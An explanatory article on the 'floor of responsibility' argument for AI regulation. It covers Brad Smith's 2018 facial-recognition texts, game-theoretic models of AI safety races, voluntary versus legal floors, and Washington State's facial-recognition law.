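# Industry self-regulation and government regulation of AI: the "floor of responsibility" argument and its critics

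## Where does the "floor of responsibility" argument come from, and what does it claim?

The "floor of responsibility" is a minimum standard of conduct that every company in a technology market would have to meet. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, introduced the phrase in December 2018 while discussing facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. He argued that without such a minimum, competition would push companies towards ever lower standards, and that only law could secure it. He and others have since made the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in general. People disagree about whether AI companies can maintain a common minimum through voluntary commitments, whether the state must set it, or whether a mixture works best.

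Self-regulation means rules that companies write, apply and enforce on themselves, alone or through an industry body, without legal compulsion. Government regulation means rules that a legislature or public authority sets and backs with legal penalties, as with milk inspection. In co-regulation, industry writes or applies the detailed rules under a legal duty or with legally required approval or supervision. Much of the current dispute concerns frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

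### Smith's texts of 2018

The argument grew out of a dispute over a government contract. In June 2018, during the controversy over the separation of immigrant children from their families at the southern US border, a Microsoft marketing post from January began to circulate on social media. It described a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal immigration agency, and mentioned that the agency might use facial recognition. Smith replied in July with a long post, Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology*. He wrote that the contract covered email, calendars and document management, and did not involve facial recognition. Some critics wanted Microsoft to cancel it anyway, and employees at Amazon and Salesforce were raising similar objections to their own companies' work. In effect, these critics were asking companies to decide what a government may do with technology.

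Smith thought this was backwards. He wrote that decisions by companies are an "inadequate substitute" for decisions by the public and its representatives. He argued that it makes more sense for an elected government to regulate companies than for unelected companies to regulate the government. He also argued that if only some companies change their practices, governments can buy from the others. He pointed to cars, aircraft, food and medicines as markets where regulation had served both consumers and producers, though he conceded that car makers had resisted it for decades. He did not yet propose a statute, but he listed open questions and asked Congress to appoint an expert commission.

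Five months later, on 6 December 2018, he spoke at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, and published a companion post, Microsoft's *Facial recognition*. He now wanted legislation in 2019, and competition became central to his argument. He wrote that a "commercial race to the bottom" would force companies to choose between social responsibility and market success, and that the only protection against it was "a floor of responsibility that supports healthy market competition". In the speech, which is available in full in the Brookings Institution's *Facial Recognition* (2018), he spoke of a "regulatory floor". He said Microsoft had turned down deals because it feared that customers would use the technology in ways that put people's rights at risk, and he did not want the market to "tip" decisively towards sellers who gave less thought to those risks.

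The July and December versions describe slightly different problems. In July Smith worried that one company's restraint is futile because the harm happens anyway through another supplier. In December he added that restraint is costly to the company that shows it. A rich company can afford that cost for a long time, but it still can't prevent the harm that happens through other suppliers. Both problems are reasons for a minimum standard that covers every company, which is perhaps why Smith did not separate them.

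He also told the Brookings audience that people in Silicon Valley assumed a company asking for regulation must be behind its rivals. He replied that Microsoft was ahead. In a recent test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, he said, the company's algorithms had ranked at or near the top among those from 45 companies. His answer rebuts the idea that Microsoft wanted help catching up, but it does less to address the suspicion that a market leader has its own reasons to favor regulation.

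### The argument step by step

Smith did not set his argument out as a list. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. A company that holds back for the public's sake loses business to competitors that do not.
2. A company should not have to choose between acting responsibly and succeeding in the market.
3. A minimum that binds every competitor removes the choice, because nobody can win business by going below it. Above the minimum, companies compete as before.
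4. Such a minimum is solid only if it rests on the rule of law.
5. Companies should nonetheless act responsibly before the law arrives.

The claim about lost business is empirical, and Smith offered little evidence for it. He cited some deals that Microsoft had refused but did not say who took them up. The underlying logic is familiar from game theory, in which each player's best move can leave all the players worse off. The claim that companies should not face the choice is a value judgement. Smith would presumably agree that a responsible company should sometimes lose a sale, since Microsoft had done so, but he was concerned about what a market can sustain if doing right always costs money.

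The case for legislation depends entirely on the claim that a solid minimum needs the rule of law. If every company could promise to respect a minimum and trust the others to keep the same promise, promises would be enough. Smith made the claim in a single sentence of the December post, writing that a solid floor requires law to govern both the technology and the organisations that develop and use it.

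Smith gave his reason in the discussion after the speech. Darrell West, the Brookings vice president chairing it, asked whether self-restraint was viable in a competitive market, where one company may decline to sell facial recognition to the police and another will sell it. Smith first said that the public's expectations of technology companies were rising and that companies should be more decisive. His main argument was that any company with the smallest dose of responsibility can easily be persuaded to comply with the law. He therefore proposed: "let's get the law in place. We'll get everybody on this new floor." On this view, companies that make voluntary promises are mainly those already inclined to behave well, while law also reaches the ones Smith was worried about, which would never have volunteered.

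A national law still binds only the companies within its reach, and Smith admitted that competition might come from countries without one. He hoped that consumers abroad would prefer products from companies with high standards. He was more confident about rules on disclosure and testing. If one important state requires companies to open their products to outside testers, the results become available everywhere, so the rule needs to pass only "somewhere that matters". This reasoning does not extend to limits on how a shop or a police force may use the technology, and Smith accepted that every jurisdiction would have to deal with those for itself.

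Smith also meant "rule of law" to apply to governments, because they use facial recognition too. He wanted the law to restrain police surveillance as well as commercial sales. He still held this wider view in July 2026, after the US Commerce Department had used export-control law to pull two of Anthropic's models worldwide over a cybersecurity risk. Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, reported that Smith thought officials were right to act on the concern but objected to their use of export controls, complaining of "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He also told Fortune (2026) that the government lacked the tools it needed. Smith's floor therefore requires rules that companies can read and plan around, not just state power.

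### Why this is not a defence of self-regulation

Smith asked for laws, but he can be mistaken for a defender of self-regulation, partly because companies like to use the word "responsibility" to describe their own conduct. In the same post in which he asked for laws, he also announced six principles for Microsoft's own work and wrote that "we should not wait for governments to act". In February 2026, he told the India AI Impact Summit that AI companies do not need laws to do the right thing in areas such as child safety, according to Hersey (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*.

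The 2018 texts contradict that reading. In July Smith said that responsible conduct by companies is no adequate substitute for law. In December he called new laws and regulations "indispensable", though he added that they do not replace responsible conduct by companies. Journalists at the time understood that he was calling for regulation. Fortune (2018) summarised the July post as an argument that facial recognition was too powerful to be left to self-regulation by technology companies. The trade publication FCW covered the speech under the headline *Microsoft president calls for government oversight on facial recognition*, and reported that he expected the states to legislate before Congress did.

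Microsoft's six principles help to show why Smith could not have counted them as the floor. They are fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. Some contain definite commitments: Microsoft's terms of service would prohibit unlawful discrimination, and the company would not deploy the technology where it believed that surveillance would endanger democratic freedoms. Elsewhere it promised only to "strive" to treat people fairly, or to "encourage" its customers to give notice and obtain consent. Microsoft wrote the rules, interprets them and decides whether it has kept them. Most importantly, the principles do not bind its competitors, so on Smith's own account they cannot stop a race to the bottom. In a follow-up eleven days later, Microsoft (2018) presented them alongside the "urgent need" for governments to adopt laws. They were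 a stopgap that addressed many of the same issues as the laws Smith was asking for.

If restraint loses business, a company that restrains itself before the law requires it is choosing to lose business. Smith defended acting early by saying that the issue is global and that everyone learns faster by starting. That is reasonable for a year or two, but less reassuring if no law is ever passed.

### Voluntary, legal and mixed floors

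Other people have built different floors out of the same materials, and they disagree mostly about law.

A voluntary floor is a common minimum that rests only on the companies' own promises. Its supporters can accept everything Smith said about competition and the need for a shared minimum, but they drop the claim that a solid minimum needs law. The most prominent current example is the accord that the White House published on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the six companies that signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The commitments centre on independent audits and internal controls, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, classed the arrangement as self-regulatory. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*,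 quote President Trump telling reporters that the companies would "be policing each other". The accord is a much better candidate for a floor than one company's principles because it covers several direct rivals, though it still has no legal penalty behind it.

Smith's position is that there should be a legal floor, a minimum that the law requires and can penalise, and it keeps all five premises. He restated it for AI as a whole in a BBC interview in October 2026, calling pledges such as the accord a good step but no longer enough. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) lists what he wanted: an emergency brake for AI systems that control critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, a legal duty to report incidents, and a decision on whether government evaluators should sign off frontier models before release. He called the last of these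 the biggest and most important.

A mixed floor is a form of co-regulation in which the law imposes the duty and industry supplies much of the detail. Its supporters accept that a solid minimum needs law, but they think the law has to ensure only that companies follow the rules and need not set every rule itself. On this view, what companies do before legislation arrives matters a good deal, because the law can later enforce the practices they develop.

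### The same reasoning, applied to frontier AI

In May 2023, Smith extended his call for law beyond facial recognition and asked the government to regulate advanced AI models, with safeguards similar to those that banks must keep against fraud and terrorism, as Kahn (2023) reported in *Microsoft*. But the clearest restatement of the reasoning comes from a legislator, Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier AI. He argued for the bill in late 2025 in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*.

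Bores asked readers to imagine two companies. Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it cuts its testing to three months in the next cycle, then to two, then to one. Bores maintained that real developers were already shortening their safety evaluations. His remedy resembles Smith's, and he also used the word "floor". When companies competed by cutting corners on cybersecurity, he wrote, "New York built a floor". Companies that hold consumer data must protect it reasonably and disclose breaches, and the state attorney general can sue those that fail.

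He supported the comparison by noting that New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial institutions in 2017 and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. This is decent evidence that a modest legal minimum does not have to drive an industry away, but weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because it does not show how far standards had been falling before the rules or how much the rules raised them.

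Bores departs from Smith's 2018 texts on who writes the rules. He argued that AI companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, so the RAISE Act sets a mixed floor, in which the largest developers write their own safety plans and the law makes those plans enforceable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act late in 2025, and the fight over it divided the industry. When Bores ran for Congress in 2026, a political fund with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent more than $7.6 million against him, while a group with $20 million from Anthropic supported him (Gioino, 2026, *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*). Bores lost the primary.

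Critics of the floor argument, in its various forms, raise three objections. The first is that promises are not binding, so companies will abandon a floor without legal force once keeping to it becomes expensive. The second is that the argument serves the companies that make it. Geo News' *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026) mentions a debate over whether executives want rules that preserve their firms' lead. Third, some critics fear that a state with the power to set the floor may do more harm than the companies would have done without one.

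## Why might markets alone fail to set safe terms for AI?

Smith's case for a legal floor starts from the claim that a company loses business by showing restraint. Economists and game theorists have studied that claim, some well before he made it. But a race between firms is only one way a market can deliver AI that is less safe than people want. AI may harm people who neither buy nor sell it. Buyers may be unable to tell a safe system from a dangerous one. And some decisions may not be for companies to make, however well the market works. These four problems often occur together, but they have different remedies, and promises between companies can solve only some of them.

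### One race in three versions

Two hypothetical firms are developing similar AI systems. Each can either be careful and test at length before release, or be fast. The table gives made-up profits for each combination of choices under three sets of assumptions.

| | Race | Trust | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms careful | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| One fast, one careful | 8 for the fast firm, 1 for the careful firm | 5 for the fast firm, 1 for the careful firm | 8 for the fast firm, 1 for the careful firm |
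| Both firms fast | 3 each | 3 each | 7 each |
| Harm to outsiders from each fast firm | none | none | 5 |

In the race version, a firm with a careful rival earns 8 by going fast and 6 by being careful. A firm with a fast rival earns 3 by going fast and 1 by being careful. Each firm therefore earns more by going fast whatever its rival does, so both go fast and earn 3, when both could have earned 6 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the race to the bottom that Smith and Bores described. An unenforced promise to be careful doesn't change the outcome, because each firm still gains 2 by breaking it.

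An expected penalty above 2 makes care the better choice, because speed earns a firm 2 more whatever its rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch a fast firm only one time in four, the fine must exceed 8, which is as much as a fast firm earns in its best case. If both firms comply, neither pays a fine and each earns 6 instead of 3, which is why a company in this position can sincerely ask for regulation.

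The trust version lowers the reward for being the only fast firm from 8 to 5, perhaps because customers shun a company that cut corners. A careful firm with a careful rival now has no reason to change, since 6 is more than 5, but a firm with a fast rival would still go fast. It is therefore stable for both firms to be careful or for both to be fast, and which happens depends on what each expects the other to do. If a firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, it earns an average of 6p + 1(1 − p) by being careful and 5p + 3(1 − p) by going fast. Being careful earns more when p is above two thirds. An outside auditor who raised each firm's confidence in the other from one half to three quarters would therefore lead both to be careful without any fines, so verified promises can be enough in this version.

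Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out the general form of this calculation. The three authors, who gave OpenAI as their affiliation, treated a firm as cooperating when it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit. Firms that cooperate in this sense still compete on everything else. The paper derives five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

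- each firm is confident that the others will cooperate;
- all of them gain a lot if everyone does;
- a firm that cooperates alone loses little;
- a firm that exploits the others' restraint gains little;
- all of them lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

Changing the fourth condition turns the race version into the trust version. The conditions also reinforce one another, because a firm that expects its rivals to be less tempted has more reason to trust them.

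Askell and colleagues thought that single-round games like these make the problem look harder than it is, because real companies meet repeatedly and can respond to a broken promise in the next round. But they added that if AI progresses very rapidly, one lead may decide the contest, which makes the real situation closer to a single round. They also conceded that firms vary in how careful they are, may cut safety without realising it, and may disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement.

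The outsiders version returns to the payoffs of 8 and 1 but lets two fast firms earn 7 each, as they might when demand is growing quickly. Each fast firm also does harm worth 5 to people who are neither its customers nor its owners, which economists call an externality. The firms together earn 14 from speed and 12 from care, so if they negotiated, they would agree to go fast. After subtracting the harm of 10, speed is worth only 4 to society as a whole, while care is worth 12. The firms have no shared interest in making an agreement that would protect the public.

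Somebody acting for the outsiders has to change the payoffs. Suppose each fast firm must pay for the 5 of harm it causes, as liability law tries to ensure. A firm now earns more from care than from speed if its rival is careful (6 against 3), but slightly less if its rival is fast (1 against 2). This turns the outsiders version into another trust problem, though an easier one, because care is the better choice if a firm believes its rival will be careful with probability above one quarter. A charge equal to the harm therefore gives the firms a reason to want a common minimum, but they still have to trust one another to keep it. Once the charge exceeds 6, care is the best choice whatever the rival does.

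AI can harm people who neither make nor buy it. When a court buys software to assess defendants before trial, the defendants suffer from its biases, as Askell and colleagues pointed out. When a shop or a police force buys facial recognition, passers-by may be wrongly identified. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to trace to one company. Others could be larger than any company or insurer can pay for, and the company then has little financial reason to prevent the part it couldn't pay for.

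Agreements between competitors can also be bad for the public. A price war hurts firms but helps their customers, so competition law forbids firms from agreeing to end one. The case for restraining competition over safety depends on that competition hurting people outside the firms, or leading the firms to make riskier products than even they wanted.

### What formal models of the AI race add

Formal models try to derive the payoffs from assumptions about how AI development works, whereas two-by-two tables take them as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The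 winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team slightly lowers its safety level, s, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, where μ measures how much skill counts relative to risk-taking. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win, where e is the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also adds to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a 1 in n chance when there are n teams. These two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity,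 the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams have only half as much enmity, they take full precautions. A larger μ also makes the race safer.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability, one third if each team knows its own, and about 42% if every team knows everything. A team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners. This seems to weaken the case that openness will make companies behave responsibly.

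But each team in the model makes a single choice and can't respond to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at every moment. They took up the question after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end both businesses. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. "Pacing" means the firms advance no faster than safety knowledge.

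Whether the firms pace depends on how dangerous racing is to them. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. If the effective risk is below (1 − g)(α − β) and both firms start level with safety knowledge, they earn more by racing forever than by pacing forever, and they do not pace. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while. Between these boundaries, racing and pacing are both stable. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

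The middle range matches the trust version of the worked example. The low range is closer to the outsiders version, because firms in this model lose only their own profits in a disaster. A disaster could be catastrophic for everyone else and still give the firms too little reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh noted that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they took into account losses beyond their own profits.

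Openness also has a different effect in the 2026 model. If a firm can hide its progress for some time before releasing an AI model, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Over much of the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore saw value in outside evaluators who track a company's internal models, and gave METR as an example. This is compatible with the 2013 result, because teams in that model learn how close the race is but have no way to retaliate. In the 2026 model, a firm can find out that its rival has broken their understanding while it can still respond.

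Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much a common rule for AI labs could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three labs each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable, while a fixed 5% goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, but finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

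The gap in risk arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and because a lab with a head start takes the prize away from its rivals. Removing the contest for the prize closes between 39% and 91% of the gap, depending on whether Gan removes it before or after the undercounting of danger.

Smith worried in July 2018 that one company's restraint was futile. In the model, if one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A voluntary pledge by all the labs to go slowly would not last in the model, because each would gain by speeding up again. The accord of September 2026 includes no such pledge and lets each company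 set its own speed. Gan concluded that the accord's audits could lower the risk but would not slow the race.

These figures depend heavily on uncertain assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, while AI researchers in surveys Gan cites gave median estimates of the danger between 5% and 10%. He also set the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the model is not evidence that real labs are under that much pressure. When he lowered the starting risk to 25%, a common rule still cut it to about 4%. With a starting risk below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. It seems plausible that one lab's restraint would achieve much less than a shared rule under other assumptions too, but the 27% is not a measurement. Gan left losses outside the labs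 out of the calculation, so his common rule is the best one for the labs but may not be the best for the public.

Firms may also race at an expected loss, as in a model published by Tan in 2025 and summarised in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026). In the model, firms compete to be first to artificial general intelligence. The expected loss from a misaligned system is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a firm compares the two positions to decide when to move. But it still reduces the firm's total return. In some cases, each firm therefore races even though the venture's risk-adjusted value is negative.

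### When regulation helps in a modelled race

Some AI races may not need a regulator. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who compete over many rounds for a final prize. Safe developers pay an extra cost and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers advance at a higher speed, s, but face a probability r of a setback that wipes out their gains. A third type starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. Developers tend to imitate whichever strategy earns the most.

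When the prize is large and close, the effect of regulation depends on two risk thresholds. A pair of unsafe developers reaches the prize s times faster than a safe pair but loses it with probability r, so developers as a group do better with safety when r is above 1 − 1/s. Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer paired with a safe one takes the whole prize. If cutting corners makes development 50% faster, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the risk is high enough that developers are careful without a rule. Below 33%, they do better as a group by taking the risk, and a rule would leave them worse off. Regulation helps only between the two thresholds, a range the paper calls the dilemma zone. With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows, and there is no longer a range in which risk alone makes developers careful.

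When the prize is distant, safe habits tend to prevail. Han and colleagues found that in such cases, at some low levels of risk, developers were too cautious and regulators should encourage them to take more risk.

"Welfare" in these results means the developers' average payoff. It excludes other people whom an unsafe system might harm, and even the extension that spreads the damage from a setback spreads it only among the developers. If the model counted outsiders, safety precautions would be worthwhile at lower levels of risk, but the developers would still imitate each other exactly as before, so regulation would help over a wider range of risks. The model is a good reason to ask how large the danger is before regulating, but its thresholds for when regulation helps are wrong for a public that shares the risk without receiving the developers' winnings.

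*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models an alternative to blanket rules. Developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and peers or an institution punish signatories who break it. In a short race, this arrangement produced socially beneficial results in every scenario considered, while punishing all risk-taking could do harm. The result supports commitments that are voluntary to join but enforceable once signed, a stronger arrangement than a floor that rests on promises alone.

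There is also a little evidence from people playing such games. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of one, taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han. Two players act as companies. A safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a one-in-five chance of being the last. Each unsafe move adds to the risk that the company loses everything at the end, including the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human participants responded to their opponent's previous move, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The result fits the idea that rivals' conduct matters as well as a player's own taste for risk, though laboratory participants are very different from company boards.

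### Buyers who cannot judge safety

A market could reward care without any agreement between firms if customers paid more for it. In the race version of the example, a premium above 2 for the careful firm would work as well as a penalty above 2 for the fast one. But customers pay a premium only if they can tell which firm is careful. Otherwise, the careful firm pays for testing and sells at the same price as everyone else.

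In the December 2018 Microsoft post, Smith hoped that competition would eventually reduce bias in facial recognition, but he expected this only if buyers knew enough about the products and could check them for accuracy and bias. Some companies were less willing than others to allow tests, so some academic comparisons had left out market leaders. When advocacy groups ran their own tests, some providers immediately dismissed the work as deficient. Smith wanted the law to require documentation that customers could understand, and to make sellers of online services provide a technical connection so that independent testers could check accuracy and bias and publish the results. He compared these testers to Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation.

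Requiring companies to disclose how good their products are is a fairly modest use of law, since it doesn't dictate how good they must be. Disclosure suits facial recognition, where a tester can run a large set of photographs and count the errors. General-purpose AI is harder to test. Askell and colleagues observed that nobody can try every possible input to such a system, and that even its developers struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which products fail is a reasonable way to learn about household appliances, but not about systems whose failures could be irreversible. Regulators who can't measure the risk may also set rules that are too strict or too lax.

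Better information also does not reduce harm to outsiders unless buyers care about that harm. A police force may know exactly how often its software misidentifies innocent people and buy it anyway because it is cheap.

### Who has the right to decide

The arguments so far are about results, so they would lose their force if companies turned out to be careful, customers well informed and outsiders unharmed. Smith's objection to rule by unelected companies, in Microsoft's July 2018 post, would still apply, because it is about who may make certain decisions, whatever those decisions are.

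Smith's example was surveillance. Suppose a company refuses to sell facial recognition to the police because it thinks the technology is too dangerous to liberty. Many people might agree with the refusal but still object to the company making the decision, because citizens who change their minds cannot vote its managers out. Smith wanted elected representatives to make any choice that involves the "balancing of public safety with the essence of our democratic freedoms". He also pointed out that an agency doing something objectionable today may do something laudable tomorrow, and he wanted the law to set principles that would outlast any one administration.

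Technical rules contain choices of this kind too. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defended private standards as the most promising way to govern AI, but accepted that a benchmark for bias requires a judgement about how much risk of discrimination is acceptable. To address the legitimacy problem, they proposed open participation, with civil society groups and academics helping to write the standards alongside companies. This would make a private standard more representative than one company's principles, but not accountable in Smith's sense, because the public did not choose the participants and cannot remove them. Mueller and Yoo also noted that taking part requires time and money, which large companies can spare more easily than charities.

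For frontier AI, the largest decision of this kind is how much risk of catastrophe to accept in exchange for faster progress. When the labs' own interests settle it, as in Gan's common rule, the danger is weighed only against what the labs stand to gain or lose. People outside the labs might prefer a slower pace, or a faster one if they are ill and hoping for new medicines.

The legitimacy argument supports letting elected bodies decide, but it doesn't show that they will decide well. A legislature that considers a rule and rejects it has also made a democratic decision. National elections also give no voice to people abroad who will live with the same systems. The argument is strongest for choices about rights and the distribution of risk, and weaker for questions such as whether a given test needs three months or six.

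### When markets reward care

Companies in many markets that reward speed have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which gain a great deal by reaching the market first, do not compete by skipping safety work. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers together make failures expensive enough to keep standards up. They thought these incentives were weaker in AI, though not absent.

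Being first may also be worth less than the race models assume, which would give companies less reason to cut safety. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the rules to become clear. Askell and colleagues cited work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first, and described their own paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases.

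Mueller and Yoo argued that a race to the bottom is neither inevitable nor likely under private standards. They imagined companies moving to a lenient standards body to write weak rules, while academics and civil society groups stayed behind and wrote strict ones. Any company that adopted the weak rules would have to explain why, and would risk a public backlash and then legislation. Existing law applies in the meantime. For example, an employer that uses AI to choose staff must still obey discrimination law. The threat of new rules gives companies another reason to behave, and Mueller and Yoo cited a study from 2000 that found empirical support for this effect.

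These pressures are real, but the problems described earlier weaken them. A company's reputation suffers only if people can see what it did, which is difficult when it skimped on an internal test. Mueller and Yoo conceded that standards against bias may bring a company costs and no immediate benefit. The threat of regulation works only while a government is willing and able to carry it out, so a voluntary system that relies on that threat also depends on the authority of law.

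Another objection is that talk of a race can start one. Askell and colleagues analysed companies as if they cared only about profit, but warned that treating them this way can be self-fulfilling. Han and colleagues suggested that rhetoric about an AI race, and about how close the finish is, might strongly influence how the race turns out. In the trust version of the worked example, a firm that is 70% confident in its rival will be careful, but it will go fast if talk of ruthless competition lowers its confidence to 60%. Its rival sees this and does the same, which seems to confirm the talk. In the race version, going fast is the better choice whatever a firm believes about its rival, so neither talk of ruthless competition nor reassurance would change its behaviour.

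## What happened when the argument was first applied, to facial recognition?

Facial recognition was the first market for which Smith proposed specific rules. Governments and companies have had eight years to act on them, long enough to check how much of the minimum he proposed is in place, who introduced it, and whether he asked for enough.

### What Microsoft asked for and what it promised

In December 2018 Microsoft proposed legal duties for companies that sell facial recognition and organisations that use it. The table pairs each duty with the closest of the six principles the company adopted for itself.

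| What Microsoft wanted the law to require | What Microsoft promised for itself |
|---|---|
| Sellers explain what their systems can and cannot do, in terms that customers and consumers understand | Transparency: document and communicate capabilities and limits |
| Sellers let independent testers check for accuracy and bias and publish the results | Fairness: strive to treat all people fairly |
| Users have qualified people review results before decisions with serious consequences | Accountability: encourage and help customers to keep people in control |
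| Users obey existing discrimination law | Non-discrimination: forbid unlawful discrimination in its terms of service |
| Users post a conspicuous notice, and anyone who then enters counts as consenting | Notice and consent: encourage private customers to give notice and obtain consent |
| Police get a court order before following a specific person in public, except in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury | Lawful surveillance: argue for safeguards, and refuse deployments that it believes endanger democratic freedoms |

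Most of the promises are weaker than the proposed duties, but two go further. Microsoft encouraged its customers to obtain consent, whereas its proposed law would have treated a shopper who walked past a sign as having agreed. Microsoft also said it would turn away some surveillance customers, which the law would not have required of any seller. The promises fall furthest short of the proposed law on testing. Microsoft had submitted algorithms to government tests, but none of its six principles promised access to independent testers.

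Smith set this minimum low on purpose. At the Brookings Institution, Darrell West asked him whether the law should require a minimum level of accuracy before the technology was widely used, and whether an image collected for one purpose, such as airport security, should be used only for that purpose. Smith did not commit to either. He expected others to ask for more, which he called "a bigger cart", but he wanted to see first whether disclosure and market pressure could reduce bias within a couple of years. If they could not, he said, more protections might be needed.

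### The case for a ban

Some people did not want facial recognition at all. The ACLU of Washington, the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, replied to Smith five days after his speech in *The best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one* (2018). It agreed with him about the dangers but thought his safeguards would fail. It argued that consent means little to a disabled or poor customer if the only grocery store in the neighbourhood scans faces, and that police had often ignored similar emergency provisions after 11 September 2001. The court orders Smith proposed applied only to following specific individuals, so a city could still scan everyone. In its view, more accurate software would not help much, because police would use it most on the communities they already watched most closely.

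The ACLU's main complaint was that Smith discussed how to govern facial recognition but took for granted that it would spread, when a democracy could still decide whether to have it. Public opinion gave some support for raising that question. West had told the same Brookings audience that, of 2,000 internet users surveyed in September, 50% viewed the software unfavourably and 27% favourably. The ACLU wanted Microsoft to stop selling the technology to governments and to back a federal moratorium on government use.

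One objection to any minimum standard is that it can legitimise a practice that the law should forbid. A police chief who has filed the right report can tell the city council that the department's system meets the state's standard. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the matter. Meanwhile, agencies install equipment and train staff, which makes a later ban more expensive.

The obvious reply is that police could already use facial recognition in most places without any special rule, so a minimum restricts them somewhat, while a failed campaign for a ban doesn't restrict them at all. Whether a minimum does harm therefore depends on what would have happened without it, particularly whether it uses up the political support that a ban would have needed.

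Smith's argument about competition does not settle the dispute, because a ban also binds every competitor. The race to the bottom is a reason to have a common rule, but how strict the rule should be depends on the harms and benefits of facial recognition, which Smith and the ACLU weighed very differently. Smith pointed to a trial in which police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days. The ACLU thought that ordinary people would have little defence against a surveillance network once it was built.

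### Washington State's law

Microsoft's home state considered a bill for each approach, but neither became law. One, in 2019, would have regulated Microsoft and Amazon directly, and Smith said its effects would reach billions of people outside the state, according to GeekWire. The other would have barred state and local government from using facial recognition until certain conditions were met, including a report from the attorney general certifying that the systems were equally accurate across races. Microsoft opposed that bill as too restrictive, according to an article by Tom Simonite that the blogger Dissent (2019) reposted as *Microsoft Wants Rules for Facial Recognition*.

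The bill that succeeded was SB 6280. ETCentric's *Washington Inks Facial Recognition Law Backed by Microsoft*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report, noted that the bill's sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft and that the company lobbied for it. The Senate passed the bill 27 to 21 on 12 March 2020 (Washington State Legislature, 2020). Governor Jay Inslee signed it on 31 March, and it took effect the following year.

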